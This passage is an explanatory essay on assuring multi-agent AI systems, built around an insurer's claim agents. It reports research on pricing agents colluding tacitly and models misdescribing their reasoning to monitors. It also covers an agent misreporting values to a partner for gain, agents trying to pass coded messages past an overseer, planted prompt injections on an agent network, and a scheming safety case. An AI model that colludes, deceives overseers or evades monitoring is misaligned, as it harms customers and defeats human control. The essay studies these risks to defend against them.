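When several firms sell the same product, each can win customers by undercutting the others, which pushes the price down towards the cost of producing one more unit. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Firms that compete repeatedly can earn more by keeping prices high and answering any cut with cuts of their own. Doing this without an agreement is called tacit collusion. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that regulators were already worried that automated pricing could keep prices high without any communication between firms.

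*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024, updated August 2026) describes the best-known experiment with language models. A separate model set each simulated firm's prices and could see every firm's past prices and its own firm's sales. The researchers told each model to maximise long-term profit, without mentioning collusion or revealing that the competitor was also a machine. The models could not send messages, but prices still rose quickly and consistently above the competitive level.

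The wording of the instructions made a large difference. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, and another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to a monopolist's. To test why, Fish and colleagues rewound a simulation, replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, and let it continue. The agent set substantially higher prices than it had without the change, which is good evidence that such reasoning contributes to the high prices. The main result also held with a much newer model, GPT-5.2.

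Results from other designs vary more. Huang and colleagues had three sellers trade and exchange messages for ten rounds, with five runs under each of three prompts. They counted a run as collusive if prices rose over the rounds or stayed high. This happened in one of five runs with a basic prompt, in none with advice to value long-term returns, and in three when the prompt also gave the sellers a patient, reward-seeking persona. Five runs per prompt are too few to rank the prompts. Even if the persona made no difference, a split as uneven as three against none would occur about one time in six.

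Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that how a firm connects a language model to the market can determine whether prices stay high. They used identical goods and gave all sales to the cheapest seller, which makes high prices especially hard to sustain. Most of the conventional learning algorithms they tested ended near the competitive price, although two copies of one algorithm stayed close to the maximum. Language models that read the raw price history and set one price every period could keep prices high against each other. Models that saw summaries and issued a range of prices with probabilities every 25 periods moved towards the competitive price.

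When Bichler and colleagues mixed different set-ups, one agent sometimes held a high price while the other learned to sell just below it. The first then occasionally cut its price to win some sales. Both prices could stay above cost even though the agents never settled on the same price. An auditor who looks only for matching prices could miss this pattern. Inspecting only the model and the prompt would also leave out what the agent remembers and how often it acts.

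Reading the agents' reasoning does not solve the problem either. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared nine models in markets with two and three sellers. It measured separately whether a model's account matched the structure of its decisions and whether the model reported its intent accurately. The most collusive model openly reported its cooperative intent but misdescribed how it reached its prices. The model whose reasoning best matched its decisions still charged more than the competitive price, so a monitor that looks only for dishonest reasoning would have no reason to flag it.

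These are simulations, but Reid and colleagues cite related evidence from a real market, a study of German petrol stations. In local markets with two or three sellers, margins rose by roughly 36% after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms, though these were not language models. The sellers gained from the higher margins, so the party best placed to inspect an algorithm may have the least reason to complain about it.

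### Feedback loops and the Flash Crash

In a feedback loop, an agent's output changes the conditions that it and others respond to next. Reid and colleagues imagine shopping agents that all switch to an insurer after it cuts its price slightly. The insurer reacts to the surge by raising its price, the agents all move to the next insurer, and the cycle repeats.

A far more expensive case occurred in financial markets on 6 May 2010, when the Flash Crash temporarily erased roughly $1 trillion from the value of US shares. According to a joint report by the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, a large trader had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the market's recent trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading firms bought many of the contracts and rapidly resold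 them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The program's design relied on volume as a sign that there were enough buyers, but much of the volume was the same contracts changing hands.

An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover. The pause did not cover individual shares, and some continued to trade at absurd prices, as low as a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Circuit breakers that could have halted the whole stock market did not trigger, because they required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, or a 20% fall after 2:30 p.m. The index was down about 9% at its low, at about 2:45 p.m.

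A short pause can break a loop if it gives people, or slower programs, time to respond. But the pause has to cover every connected part, and its trigger has to suit the kind of failure. The insurer's hourly payment cap would stop a payment agent that was paying out too much, but it wouldn't stop the assessment agent from refusing valid claims.

### Too many requests for one resource

Agents can congest a shared resource without colluding or making an error. In a simulation by Huang and colleagues, five agents shared a server with 20 units of computing capacity per round, and each could request between 2 and 8 units. If the total exceeded 20, the server multiplied every request by (20 / total)².

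If all five agents request 4 units, each receives 4. If one requests 5 while the others still request 4, it receives 5 × (20/21)² ≈ 4.5 and the others receive about 3.6 each. If all five request 5, each receives only 3.2. An agent therefore gains by requesting more on its own, but all five are worse off if they all do it.

The agents overloaded the server under all three prompts. Telling them to prioritize the system's capacity over their own results reduced the waste but did not end it, even though they received a report on the shortfall each round. A limit enforced by the server would have been more reliable than the instruction.

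### A procedure for the insurer

The insurer should start by mapping who sends what to whom. Its existing control diagram shows authority and feedback, but agents also affect one another through shared files, queues and budgets.

| From | To | What passes | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | Assessment agent | A file with one monthly income | June's earnings are missing |
| Assessment agent | Payment agent | A decision and an amount | A correction arrives after the money has left |
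| Assessment agent | Intake agent, through the claims database | A record of past refusals | One wrong refusal makes the next more likely |
| All three agents | One another, through a shared computing budget | Requests for capacity | A rush of storm claims delays urgent payments |

Reid and colleagues advise replacing free text between agents with fixed fields, so that software can detect missing information. Drawing on their work with agent teams, GitHub's engineers similarly describe the usual problem as "missing structure, not model capability". But the insurer's single box for monthly income is already a fixed field, so fixed fields help only if someone chooses the right ones.

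**Engineers should test the assembled system over many rounds.** Testing one claim at a time cannot reveal whether a refusal recorded in the claims database makes later refusals more likely. Suppose the assessment agent wrongly refuses 6% of valid claims from freelancers with a clean record and 12% from those with an earlier refusal. The engineers would see this only if they invented claimants who claim several times and let their records build up. They should also delay messages, remove documents and make two sources contradict each other, to see whether the other agents contain the fault or pass it on.

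A few runs without a failure are weak evidence that failures are rare. Huang and colleagues also tested whether two agents could invent a code to slip a number past a third, and the agents never succeeded in ten runs. By the earlier formula for samples without errors, that result is compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. The researchers used only GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, so the result is even weaker evidence about current ones. To rule out a failure rate above 1%, the insurer would need about 300 runs without a failure.

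**The log should cover every agent that handles a claim.** Each message, file and payment in a claim should carry the claim's number, the sender, the time and the agent's version. The log should also record what the receiving agent inferred. For the photographer's claim, it would show that the intake agent read a year of statements and sent the figure €3,000, which the assessment agent treated as her earnings in June. The insurer can test the log by timing how long a reviewer takes to reconstruct the decision on a finished claim.

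Sometimes several reasonable steps combine to cause harm and no single step is to blame, so the insurer should name in advance who is responsible for the whole process. Logs may also become harder to read. According to Reid and colleagues, the system card for Anthropic's Fable 5 discusses the model's tendency to write illegible reasoning after training for performance. A required field for a plain-language explanation in each message would help, although the explanation may not match how the agent reached its decision.

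**Limits should cover the whole system.** The hourly cap should apply to all payments together, however many copies of the payment agent are running. Similar limits could cover the number of agents, their computing use and the share of claims refused in a day. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) goes further, proposing that groups of agents be monitored as they run, with rewards and sanctions that make following the rules the most profitable choice. Its argument is theoretical, but a result from Huang and colleagues is consistent with it. When agents could move one another up a queue for free, two tended to form an alliance and shut out a third, but the alliance was only temporary when each move cost $80.

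**Staff should rehearse shutting the agents down.** When one agent is stopped, others may keep working on its last instructions, and helper agents it started may keep running. Reid and colleagues recommend a shutdown command that passes down to every helper, and a time limit on each helper in case the command fails. The insurer could stage a fault on a quiet morning, order a stop and measure how long payments continue. Staff should then try to pay an urgent claim by hand, because a family without a hotel room cannot wait for the agents to restart.

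### When other organisations' agents join in

All this assumes the insurer controls every agent. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers based on the rules that all the interacting agents share.

| Tier | Example for the insurer | What its overseer can see | What its overseer can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One governing organisation | Its own three agents | Every agent, message and log | Any agent, or all of them |
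| Several organisations under agreed rules | Garages' agents quoting for repairs on a shared platform | Its own agents, and whatever the agreement obliges others to share | Its own agents; the platform operator can suspend a garage or pause trading |
| Open environment | Unknown agents that file claims for customers | Its own agents and the messages that reach them | Only its own side of the exchange |

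On the repair platform, the insurer might notice that quotes are rising but could not tell whether the cause was collusion or more expensive parts. The operator sees every garage's quotes, so it is better placed to investigate. The agreement should therefore specify who monitors prices, which logs the garages must provide and who can order a pause. It should also require joint tests, because the insurer cannot bring a garage's agent into its own test environment. A waiting period before orders become final would give people time to cancel mistaken orders.

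In an open environment, the insurer may not know who runs the other agent, or whether several apparent customers are one person. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 human owners. Another study recorded 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents in Moltbook posts. A claimant's document could contain similar instructions, and the intake agent might pass them to the assessment agent. The insurer's best protection is to treat incoming text as untrusted and limit what its own agents can do.

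A company can enter this tier without deciding to. If customers start using personal agents to file claims, an intake agent that the insurer tested with people will be negotiating with software, and nobody outside the insurer has to announce the change.

### What the simulations and the teamwork are worth

Many of the experiments make failure easy to find, because researchers choose the incentives, script some of the bad advice and give agents few ways to check it. Deployed systems are often simpler. In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that organisations rarely connected agents by design, and that coding tools were the main exception. In many customer-facing systems, only one agent was active at a time and it received the whole original request, which leaves little room for the failures described here.

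A short simulation may also miss a loop that takes months to build, and other companies' agents will change after the test. Google DeepMind researchers, whose work Pierucci and colleagues build on, have called for shared benchmarks and test environments for groups of agents. Until those exist, simulations are better for finding ways a system can fail than for estimating how often it will.

Some supposedly emergent failures may be single-agent errors. In one experiment by Huang and colleagues, an agent that knew the values of squares on a map had to report them to a partner, and 72 of its 128 reports were false. It often understated the best squares and then took them itself, which looks strategic. But all eight runs used the same set-up, so they don't show how many values the agent would have misreported if it had nothing to gain. The distinction matters because a more accurate model might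 fix a reading error, but not an incentive to mislead.

Coordination also has drawbacks. Showing every document to every agent would prevent many omissions, but it would use more computing power and expose more private data. In tests that Reid and colleagues cite, models leaked private information in roughly 40% of meeting summaries, despite explicit instructions to protect it. A central agent that checks the other agents' work can also spread its own mistakes to the whole group. The number of possible one-way connections grows quickly, from 6 among three agents to 870 among thirty.

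The insurer should therefore ask whether it needs two agents to decide a lost-earnings claim. One agent could read the bank statements and make the decision, so June could not be lost in a handoff. The insurer would give up the chance to have a second agent check the first one's reading, but the current assessment agent cannot do this because it never sees the statements. Running the same 200 test claims through a single agent would show whether the simpler design makes fewer mistakes. The payment agent should stay separate, so that no agent can both approve a claim and send the money.

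## Recording design assumptions and checking that they still hold

Suppose an auditor checks whether the agents followed their specifications in 100 of the insurer's refused lost-earnings claims. The intake agent put each claimant's average monthly income in the file, and the assessment agent refused claims well above that figure, as their specifications required. All 100 refusals, including the wedding photographer's, therefore pass the check.

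The audit shows that the agents follow their specifications, but not that following them prevents harm, because the auditor treats the specifications as the definition of a correct decision. To find the fault, someone has to check the bank statements to see whether an average month represents what a claimant really earned.

### Correcting errors and questioning the rule

The organisational theorist Chris Argyris and his collaborator Donald Schön distinguished two ways of correcting an error. Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, illustrates them with a thermostat set to 68 degrees. Turning on the heat when the room gets colder, without questioning the setting, is *single-loop learning*. *Double-loop learning* would mean asking whether 68 degrees is the right setting.

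Argyris argues that management information systems, quality controls and even audits of those controls serve single-loop learning. In one example, a newspaper's top managers competed with one another and hoped a clearer structure and a tighter financial system would reduce the rivalry. A year after they introduced both, some errors had disappeared, but the harder ones had moved into the new system, where managers found them even more difficult to deal with. His evidence comes from organisations he studied or advised, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

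The insurer could easily respond to its 6.5% error rate in the same way, by retraining the assessment agent. Retraining would correct errors within the existing design, but the photographer's claim will succeed only if someone questions the income box.

Argyris also explains why the people with the power to change a rule may not see what is wrong with it. Senior managers need figures they can compare across departments, so their reports contain results but not the process behind them. Frontline staff know the process, but much of what they know does not fit into such a report.

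### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated calculation to find people who might have received too much in welfare. The scheme, known as Robodebt, used simple arithmetic and no AI, but it relied on nearly the same assumption as the insurer's income box. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the Department of Human Services took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year. It then compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to prove that they had not under-reported their income. If they did not prove it, the department demanded money back.

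Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight from July to December, then stops working and receives benefits from January to June. She correctly reports no income for those 13 fortnights. Averaging her annual income of A$13,000 over the whole year gives A$500 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$6,500, even though the tax record and the division are both correct. Peter Whiteford, who analysed averaging for a later Royal Commission, notes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the method suits students particularly badly because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

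An official who checked her case alone would have seen nothing irregular, because someone who really had earned A$500 every fortnight and reported none of it would have had the same annual total and average. The official would have needed payslips or bank records to tell the two cases apart, and the department left recipients to find them. It therefore also assumed that people who could not disprove a debt owed it.

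Several officials had seen the problem. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* describes objections from January 2015, before the scheme began. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, emailed her concerns about the "smoothing process". Kimber, another official, drafted an email saying that current policy and legislation did not support the proposal, but a later edit softened the wording. In early 2016, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer at Human Services, raised concerns with her supervisor and an internal help desk. The Canberra Times reports that her warnings went unheeded and that she retired in mid-2017.

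The proposal that a cabinet committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. In January 2017, after public criticism, Human Services paused the scheme to improve how it dealt with recipients, a single-loop repair that left averaging in place. The scheme resumed after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, found in April that it met legal and policy requirements. Averaging continued until the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that averaging alone gave no proper legal basis for a debt. Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* says Human Services then took six weeks to disclose the advice to Social Services.

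By then the scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Royal Commission concluded in 2023 that Robodebt was flawed from the start. Averaging did not calculate income the way the law required, often gave wrong results, and led to demands that caused suffering.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated six people and cleared four. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they prepared the cabinet submission. It also found that Wilson, who had questioned averaging in 2015, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman about it in 2017.

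The assumption was known, but the people who approved and investigated the scheme did not get the information they needed to test it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommends that the departments document the basis for such assumptions, including the sources of their data, and give this to the finance department for testing. It also recommends better ways for frontline staff to give feedback, and a system for bringing important tribunal decisions to senior officials' attention. With that system, an appeal about one debt could lead officials to review the rule used for thousands of others.

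### Leveson's programme for checking assumptions

*A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* (Leveson, 2015) describes a way to check design assumptions routinely. The method starts during design, when engineers write down each assumption next to the decision that depends on it. The paper's main example is TCAS, a device that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. Its designers assumed that air traffic would not exceed 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile for 20 years. Many of the device's calculations depend on that figure, so engineers have to redo them if traffic exceeds it.

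A hazard analysis such as STPA supplies further assumptions, including that each safeguard works. The programme then combines several kinds of protection, shown here for the insurer's assumption about average income.

| Term | Meaning | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping action | A measure that keeps the assumption true or prevents the hazard | The claim form asks for earnings in the period of the claim |
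| Hedging action | A preparation for the assumption's failure | Examiners stand ready to decide claims from bank statements |
| Signpost | A foreseeable change that triggers a planned response | The insurer starts selling policies to seasonal workers, so engineers must repeat the analysis |
| Assumption checking | Monitoring during operation for failures that nobody planned for | An examiner regularly compares averages with real earnings |
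| Leading indicator | A warning sign that the assumption is failing or weakening | The gap between average and real earnings grows |

For each leading indicator, Leveson wants a record of the assumption behind it, how and when someone will check it, and what they will do if the assumption has failed. Managers should agree on the response in advance, because people under pressure tend to explain away bad news. She adds that an independent group may have to do the checking instead of the project's own managers.

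The collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 shows what can happen if nobody has that job. Safety depended on two controllers being on duty, on pilots following TCAS when it contradicted a controller, and on airlines training them to do so. The control centre had been breaking the staffing assumption at night for some time. The airline had long failed to provide the training, and apparently either nobody was responsible for checking this or the person responsible didn't check. Checks could have revealed all of these failures before the collision.

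People had found safety problems at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, before it released the toxic chemical methyl isocyanate in 1984, in one of the worst industrial accidents in history. The design relied on a refrigeration unit to keep the chemical at a safe temperature. When the company turned the unit off, most likely to save money, it also raised the temperature that triggered the alarm, which could then no longer give an early warning. An audit two years before the accident had found that many safety devices were inoperable or inadequate, and a similar accident had killed one person the previous year. Union Carbide did not make sure that anyone fixed the faults. Leveson concludes that detecting problems is not enough without a management process that leads to action.

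Some evidence suggests that the method finds warning signs people would otherwise miss. Leveson describes a trial in which Dokas and colleagues used a related technique to identify 43 warning signs at a drinking water plant. The staff had been monitoring only six of them, and they considered 14 important enough to add to the plant's safety system. The trial did not measure whether this prevented any accidents.

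### Whether an assumption could fail

Most risk assessments combine how bad an event would be with how likely it is. Leveson replaces likelihood with *vulnerability*, whether the assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime. She does this because nobody can reliably calculate the probability that software will issue a harmful command or that staff will change their habits. Analysts who calculate a probability anyway often leave out such causes. Boeing estimated that a battery problem on its 787 aircraft would occur once in 10 million flight hours, but it occurred twice in the first 52,000, nearly 400 times the expected rate.

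Low estimates also lead people to drop a hazard before they have studied how it might arise. Leveson writes that she has helped investigate many accidents in which this happened. People tend to think an event is unlikely if they can't think of how it could happen, so a low estimate may only reflect a lack of imagination.

She accepts that plausibility could be called a stand-in for likelihood, but argues that choosing between "possible" and "impossible" leaves less room for error than choosing a figure such as 3.5 in 10 million. The choice still takes judgement, since she would ignore the danger of a meteorite hitting an aircraft, which is possible but has never happened. Her approach helps mainly by keeping an awkward possibility on the list until someone has looked into it. Data on frequency, where they exist, still help to decide which problem to fix first.

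### Tying a measure to a claim

Leveson's indicators need a definite point at which somebody must act. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, includes such a point in its safety performance indicators. The standard requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines an indicator as a measured value and a threshold that must relate to a specific claim in the safety case. If the value crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the engineers have to revise their argument.

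A camera's 1% miss rate for pedestrians is not yet an indicator, because whether 1% is acceptable depends on the car's other sensors. How smoothly a car takes corners is an indicator only if a safety claim depends on it.

Some thresholds make sense only for a whole fleet. Suppose the safety case allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres, and the fleet has driven 50 million. If incidents occur independently at the permitted rate, there is a 39% chance of at least one by then, so a single incident is weak evidence that the true rate is higher. The chance of three or more is only about 1.4%, so three incidents would be strong evidence that it is.

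In its safety case, the insurer might state that the income figure in each file is close to what the claimant earned in the period of the claim. A suitable indicator would be the share of sampled claims in which the two differ by more than 25%, with a threshold of 5%. If the insurer instead measured how often the intake agent calculates the average correctly, the rate would be very high even if the averages were far from what claimants earned in that period.

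*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) points out that a claim can be false even though its indicator shows no violation. A large safety case also contains too many claims to give each one an indicator. The paper therefore proposes additional indicators to check whether the existing ones are adequate. One would trigger when a loss occurs without warning from indicators lower in the safety case, which would mean the engineers had been monitoring the wrong things. The paper presents this as initial work and does not show that it prevents losses.

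### When a safety case expires

A safety case for an AI model may become outdated within months. In a 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend), because it would need both great skill at avoiding detection and awareness of its own situation, and it had failed tests of these abilities.

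*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines how long that safety case would remain valid. The safety case covered "immediate successors" within four months, but the reviewers found this limit informal and not tied to anything measurable. A model that improved quickly could invalidate the argument after one month, and the four-month limit would not reveal this.

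Google DeepMind also had commercial reasons to build the abilities whose absence made the model safe. An agent that understands its situation can do more useful work unsupervised, and avoiding detection takes creativity and planning, which customers also want. The reviewers therefore want a safety case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it. It should list the events that require a new assessment, such as a model update, a jump in test results or a wider deployment. It should also limit its scope to a stated model version, setting and level of ability, and describe how information from daily operation will reach the people who maintain the safety case.

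Such limits require a clear description of the system. The reviewers could not tell whether the safety case covered only the model or also its tools and memory. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. If another department had begun to use the model, nobody outside could have known whether the safety case still applied.

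The reviewers worked mostly from published documents and had little contact with Google DeepMind. They were also unsure whether the company had used the safety case to decide whether to deploy a model or had meant it as research. An informal time limit is easier to excuse in a research paper, but a company that relies on a safety case to release a model needs to know when to stop relying on it.

### How ordinary work wears assumptions away

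An assumption can also fail without a new model, a wider deployment or any deliberate decision. Analysts can study how this happens with the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). They divide the work into functions and describe up to six aspects of each: what starts it, what it produces, what must be in place beforehand, what it uses up, what regulates it and how much time it has. One function's output often feeds or regulates another. Analysts can then ask what happens if several functions perform at the poor end of their normal range at once, even though none has failed.

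Carlucci and colleagues applied FRAM to their generic AI company, where developers assign agents to write code for internal systems. Automated tests and human reviewers determine whether the code is accepted, and a monitoring team looks at sessions after they end. Two background functions provide the computing infrastructure and set the rules. Carlucci and colleagues identified four patterns.

**Controls weaken together.** The same policies govern the developers, the agent, the reviewers and the monitoring team. Under pressure to work faster, staff grant more exceptions to the agent's permissions and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. Review requirements stay the same while the amount of code grows. Each of these decisions is reasonable, but they all weaken the safeguards. If three independent checks each miss 10% of harmful changes, one harmful change in 1,000 gets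 past all three. If each check misses 20%, eight in 1,000 do. If the checks also begin to miss the same changes, up to 200 in 1,000 could get through.

A monitoring team sets its alarms to suit the current model's behaviour. After an upgrade, the agent may be more capable or make different mistakes, but the alarms stay the same until someone adjusts them.

**The agent's code becomes the standard.** Agents read existing code before they write more. Over months, they also write many of the tests and much of the documentation that people use to judge whether new code is normal. Suppose an agent habitually records missing payments as zero and writes tests that expect zero. If a developer later corrects the mistake, those tests will fail.

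**Reviewers start from the agent's explanation.** The agent submits its code with an explanation of what the code does. A reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to check whether the code matches it instead of judging the code independently. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this affects careful reviewers too, so giving them more time would not solve the problem.

Carlucci and colleagues derived these patterns from public documents rather than by observing a company. FRAM is designed for studying work as people actually do it, but the documents only describe how the work is supposed to be done. They used a language model to help suggest patterns, and discarded two that did not hold up. The method assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the controls, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately evades monitoring.

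Other research partly supports two of the patterns. The GitHub reviewers followed by Yu and colleagues approved more of the agents' code over time, which fits the idea of drift. Some developers interviewed at Microsoft and elsewhere assumed an agent's plan accurately described its work, which largely matches the pattern about explanations. The study offers a plausible mechanism for the other two patterns but no measurements. A company could look for all four by tracking how much of its agents' activity it monitors, how long staff take to respond to alerts, how much code each reviewer handles, and the number and age of permission exceptions.

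### A register for the insurer

El Badaoui, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing a Novel Systems Thinking approach inspired by STPA*, offer a template for recording assumptions, which they developed for UK road safety. For any instruction or piece of information that one part of a system relies on, they ask whether it is available when needed, arrives in time and is accurate, who has authority over it, and within what limits it is valid. They record each answer as an assumption with an indicator, a threshold, an owner and a corrective action.

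Asking about limits might expose the insurer's fault, since it means asking which claimants and months the average income in the file describes. The average is accurate, so asking about accuracy would not expose the fault. The insurer's register could begin with these five entries.

| Assumption | Indicator | Trigger | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A claimant's average month is close to what they earned in the period of the claim | In a monthly sample of 100 lost-earnings claims, the number in which the two differ by more than 25% | 6 or more | Head of claims quality | The claims director suspends automated refusals of these claims, and examiners decide them from bank statements |
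| The assessment agent runs on the model that the insurer tested | The version number in the log | Any change | Lead engineer | Examiners decide claims until the new version passes the 200 test claims |
| Reviewers recognise a wrong refusal when they have the bank statements | The number they catch out of 20 planted errors a month | Fewer than 16 | Head of training | Each reviewer gets fewer claims, and a second person checks refusals |
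| People appeal if the insurer wrongly refuses their claim | In a quarterly check of refusals at least three months old, the share of wrong ones that claimants appealed, by income group | One group's share is less than half the other's | Complaints manager | Examiners reopen similar refusals without waiting for an appeal |
| People fill in their own claims | The share of claimants in a monthly phone survey who used a personal AI agent | More than 2% | Head of security | Engineers test the intake agent with claims that such agents have written |

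The check on average income would probably have exposed the original fault within a month. Suppose the insurer receives 500 lost-earnings claims a week, and the 50 people it wrongly refuses because it uses average income all earned at least 25% more than usual during the claim period. Then at least 10% of claims violate the assumption, and a sample of 100 would have about a 94% chance of reaching the trigger. If only 2% of claims violated the assumption, the check would raise an alarm in fewer than one month in 50.

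The entry about appeals is meant to catch the mistake made in Robodebt, which treated people who did not disprove a debt as owing it. At the appeal rates assumed earlier, 50% for ordinary claimants and 10% for people with irregular incomes, the entry would trigger a response as soon as the check had found enough wrong refusals in both groups to compare them. None of the owners should have a bonus that depends on how many claims the agents decide without help.

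### Endless lists, obvious facts and people without standing

The insurer could keep adding assumptions to its list indefinitely. For example, it also assumes that its clocks are right, that banks issue genuine statements and that claimants can read its letters. When Leveson and colleagues applied an early version of her approach to the management of NASA's Space Shuttle programme, they listed 250 risks. Leveson considers that number manageable because NASA was already collecting 600 measures a month, and because shaping and hedging actions could deal with most of the risks without constant checking. However, those 600 measures did not help anyone foresee the loss of the shuttle *Columbia*. The insurer should rank its assumptions by the harm that would follow if they failed, check the worst ones regularly, and record which ones it has decided not to monitor.

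Assumptions that seem too obvious to mention are harder to record. The engineers who designed the income box probably never thought of "people earn about the same every month" as an assumption, particularly if they receive a salary themselves. A freelancer would notice it at once, so the insurer should ask people with different working lives to fill in the form before launch. For each box in the file, it could also ask whose correct entry would be misleading. Some assumptions will still go unnoticed until they cause harm. When one does, Leveson recommends finding out why it was missing from the list, because the same blind spot may have hidden others.

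Robodebt's critics easily identified the assumption, but they lacked the power to change the scheme or did not use it. Taylor was a compliance officer who could write to her supervisor and a help desk. Wilson was a deputy secretary, but her early doubts did not stop the scheme. Argyris would expect this, because errors are much harder to correct when doing so means questioning a policy or getting a colleague into trouble. A register gives a critic some help, because she no longer has to persuade her managers that the design is wrong, only show that an indicator has crossed a threshold they agreed to when they had less to lose. She should also be able to add an entry herself and send it to someone outside her chain of command.

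This works only if people fill in the register honestly. An official willing to mislead an ombudsman could also falsely record that lawyers had approved an assumption. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme therefore recommended a legal duty for departments to assist the Ombudsman's investigations, and a further power for the Ombudsman to obtain information. At the insurer, whoever checks the register should likewise be able to get the bank statements without going through the team that designed the income box.

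## Choosing metrics and knowing what they miss

Every entry in the insurer's register relies on a number crossing a threshold, but the danger can grow without that happening. The number may measure the wrong thing, or it may stop measuring the right thing once somebody starts rewarding people or models for improving it. The harm may also be so rare that the count stays at zero until an accident happens.

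### Injury rates and explosions

Refineries and chemical plants have long recorded how often their workers get hurt. Most of those injuries are falls and cuts, so injury rates are a poor guide to whether a tank will explode. Leveson cites the investigation report on major incidents at BP's complex in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000. It suggested that companies may get a false sense of safety from managing personal injury rates instead of process safety, which concerns leaks, fires and explosions. In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers, and the US Chemical Safety Board found that managers there had also relied on a low personal injury rate.

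The insurer would make the same mistake if it judged its agents by the share of claims they decide within a day, because a quick wrong refusal would count as a success.

Collecting more metrics does not solve this. NASA was collecting 600 a month before the shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, killing all seven astronauts. Insulating foam had struck the wing during launch. NASA knew that foam had come off on earlier flights, but those flights had landed safely, and managers had come to treat foam loss as a maintenance issue.

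Industry has also spent decades looking for a few warning signs that would work in any plant, such as a maintenance backlog or the number of small leaks. Leveson sees little progress and suspects that such signs may not exist. An insurer that buys a standard dashboard for AI agents should therefore check each metric against its own list of hazards.

Even when a metric measures the right outcome, people can credit an improvement to the wrong cause. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, call one version of this a "risk subsidy". For example, a manufacturer adds both automatic emergency braking and self-driving software to a car. The car crashes less often than the average older car, but only because of the brakes. The software makes it less safe than it would be with a human driver. At the insurer, a better claim form might prevent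 50 wrong decisions a week while a cheaper model adds 20. The total would fall from 200 to 170, and the director might credit the new model. Running the old and new models on the same test claims would show that the new one makes more wrong decisions.

### Harm too rare to count

Koopman and Widen also explain why a death rate is little help in judging the safety of a new fleet of self-driving cars. Road traffic in the United States causes about one death per 74 million miles, and when they wrote, robotaxi companies were each claiming perhaps one to three million miles. Over 3 million miles, a fleet ten times as deadly as ordinary traffic would cause only 0.4 deaths on average (10 × 3/74), and would have a two-in-three chance of causing none. Minor crashes are common enough to give a usable rate sooner, but nobody yet knows how well they predict deaths. One faulty software update could also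 cause a cluster of severe crashes in a fleet with a good record.

Engineers who can't count accidents often calculate their probability instead. Leveson lists well-known accidents in systems where somebody had calculated the probability of an accident as one in a billion or less. They include Chernobyl, Fukushima, Texas City, Deepwater Horizon, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine and the losses of the shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia*. She also cites a report by Follensbee on five accidents and one near-accident involving large transport aircraft, all with similarly low estimates. In several of these cases, people had used the estimate to decide they didn't need specific protection against the event.

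These lists contain only systems that failed, so they do not show how often such estimates are wrong. But if the estimates were sound, the lists should be very short.

For the insurer, the equivalent is an agent sending thousands of medical records to a stranger. That has never happened, but as with a sample that contains no errors, this is weak evidence that it won't. The insurer can learn more by measuring its safeguards, for example by having staff try every week to send invented records to an unapproved address and counting how many get through.

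### Goodhart's law and its four variants

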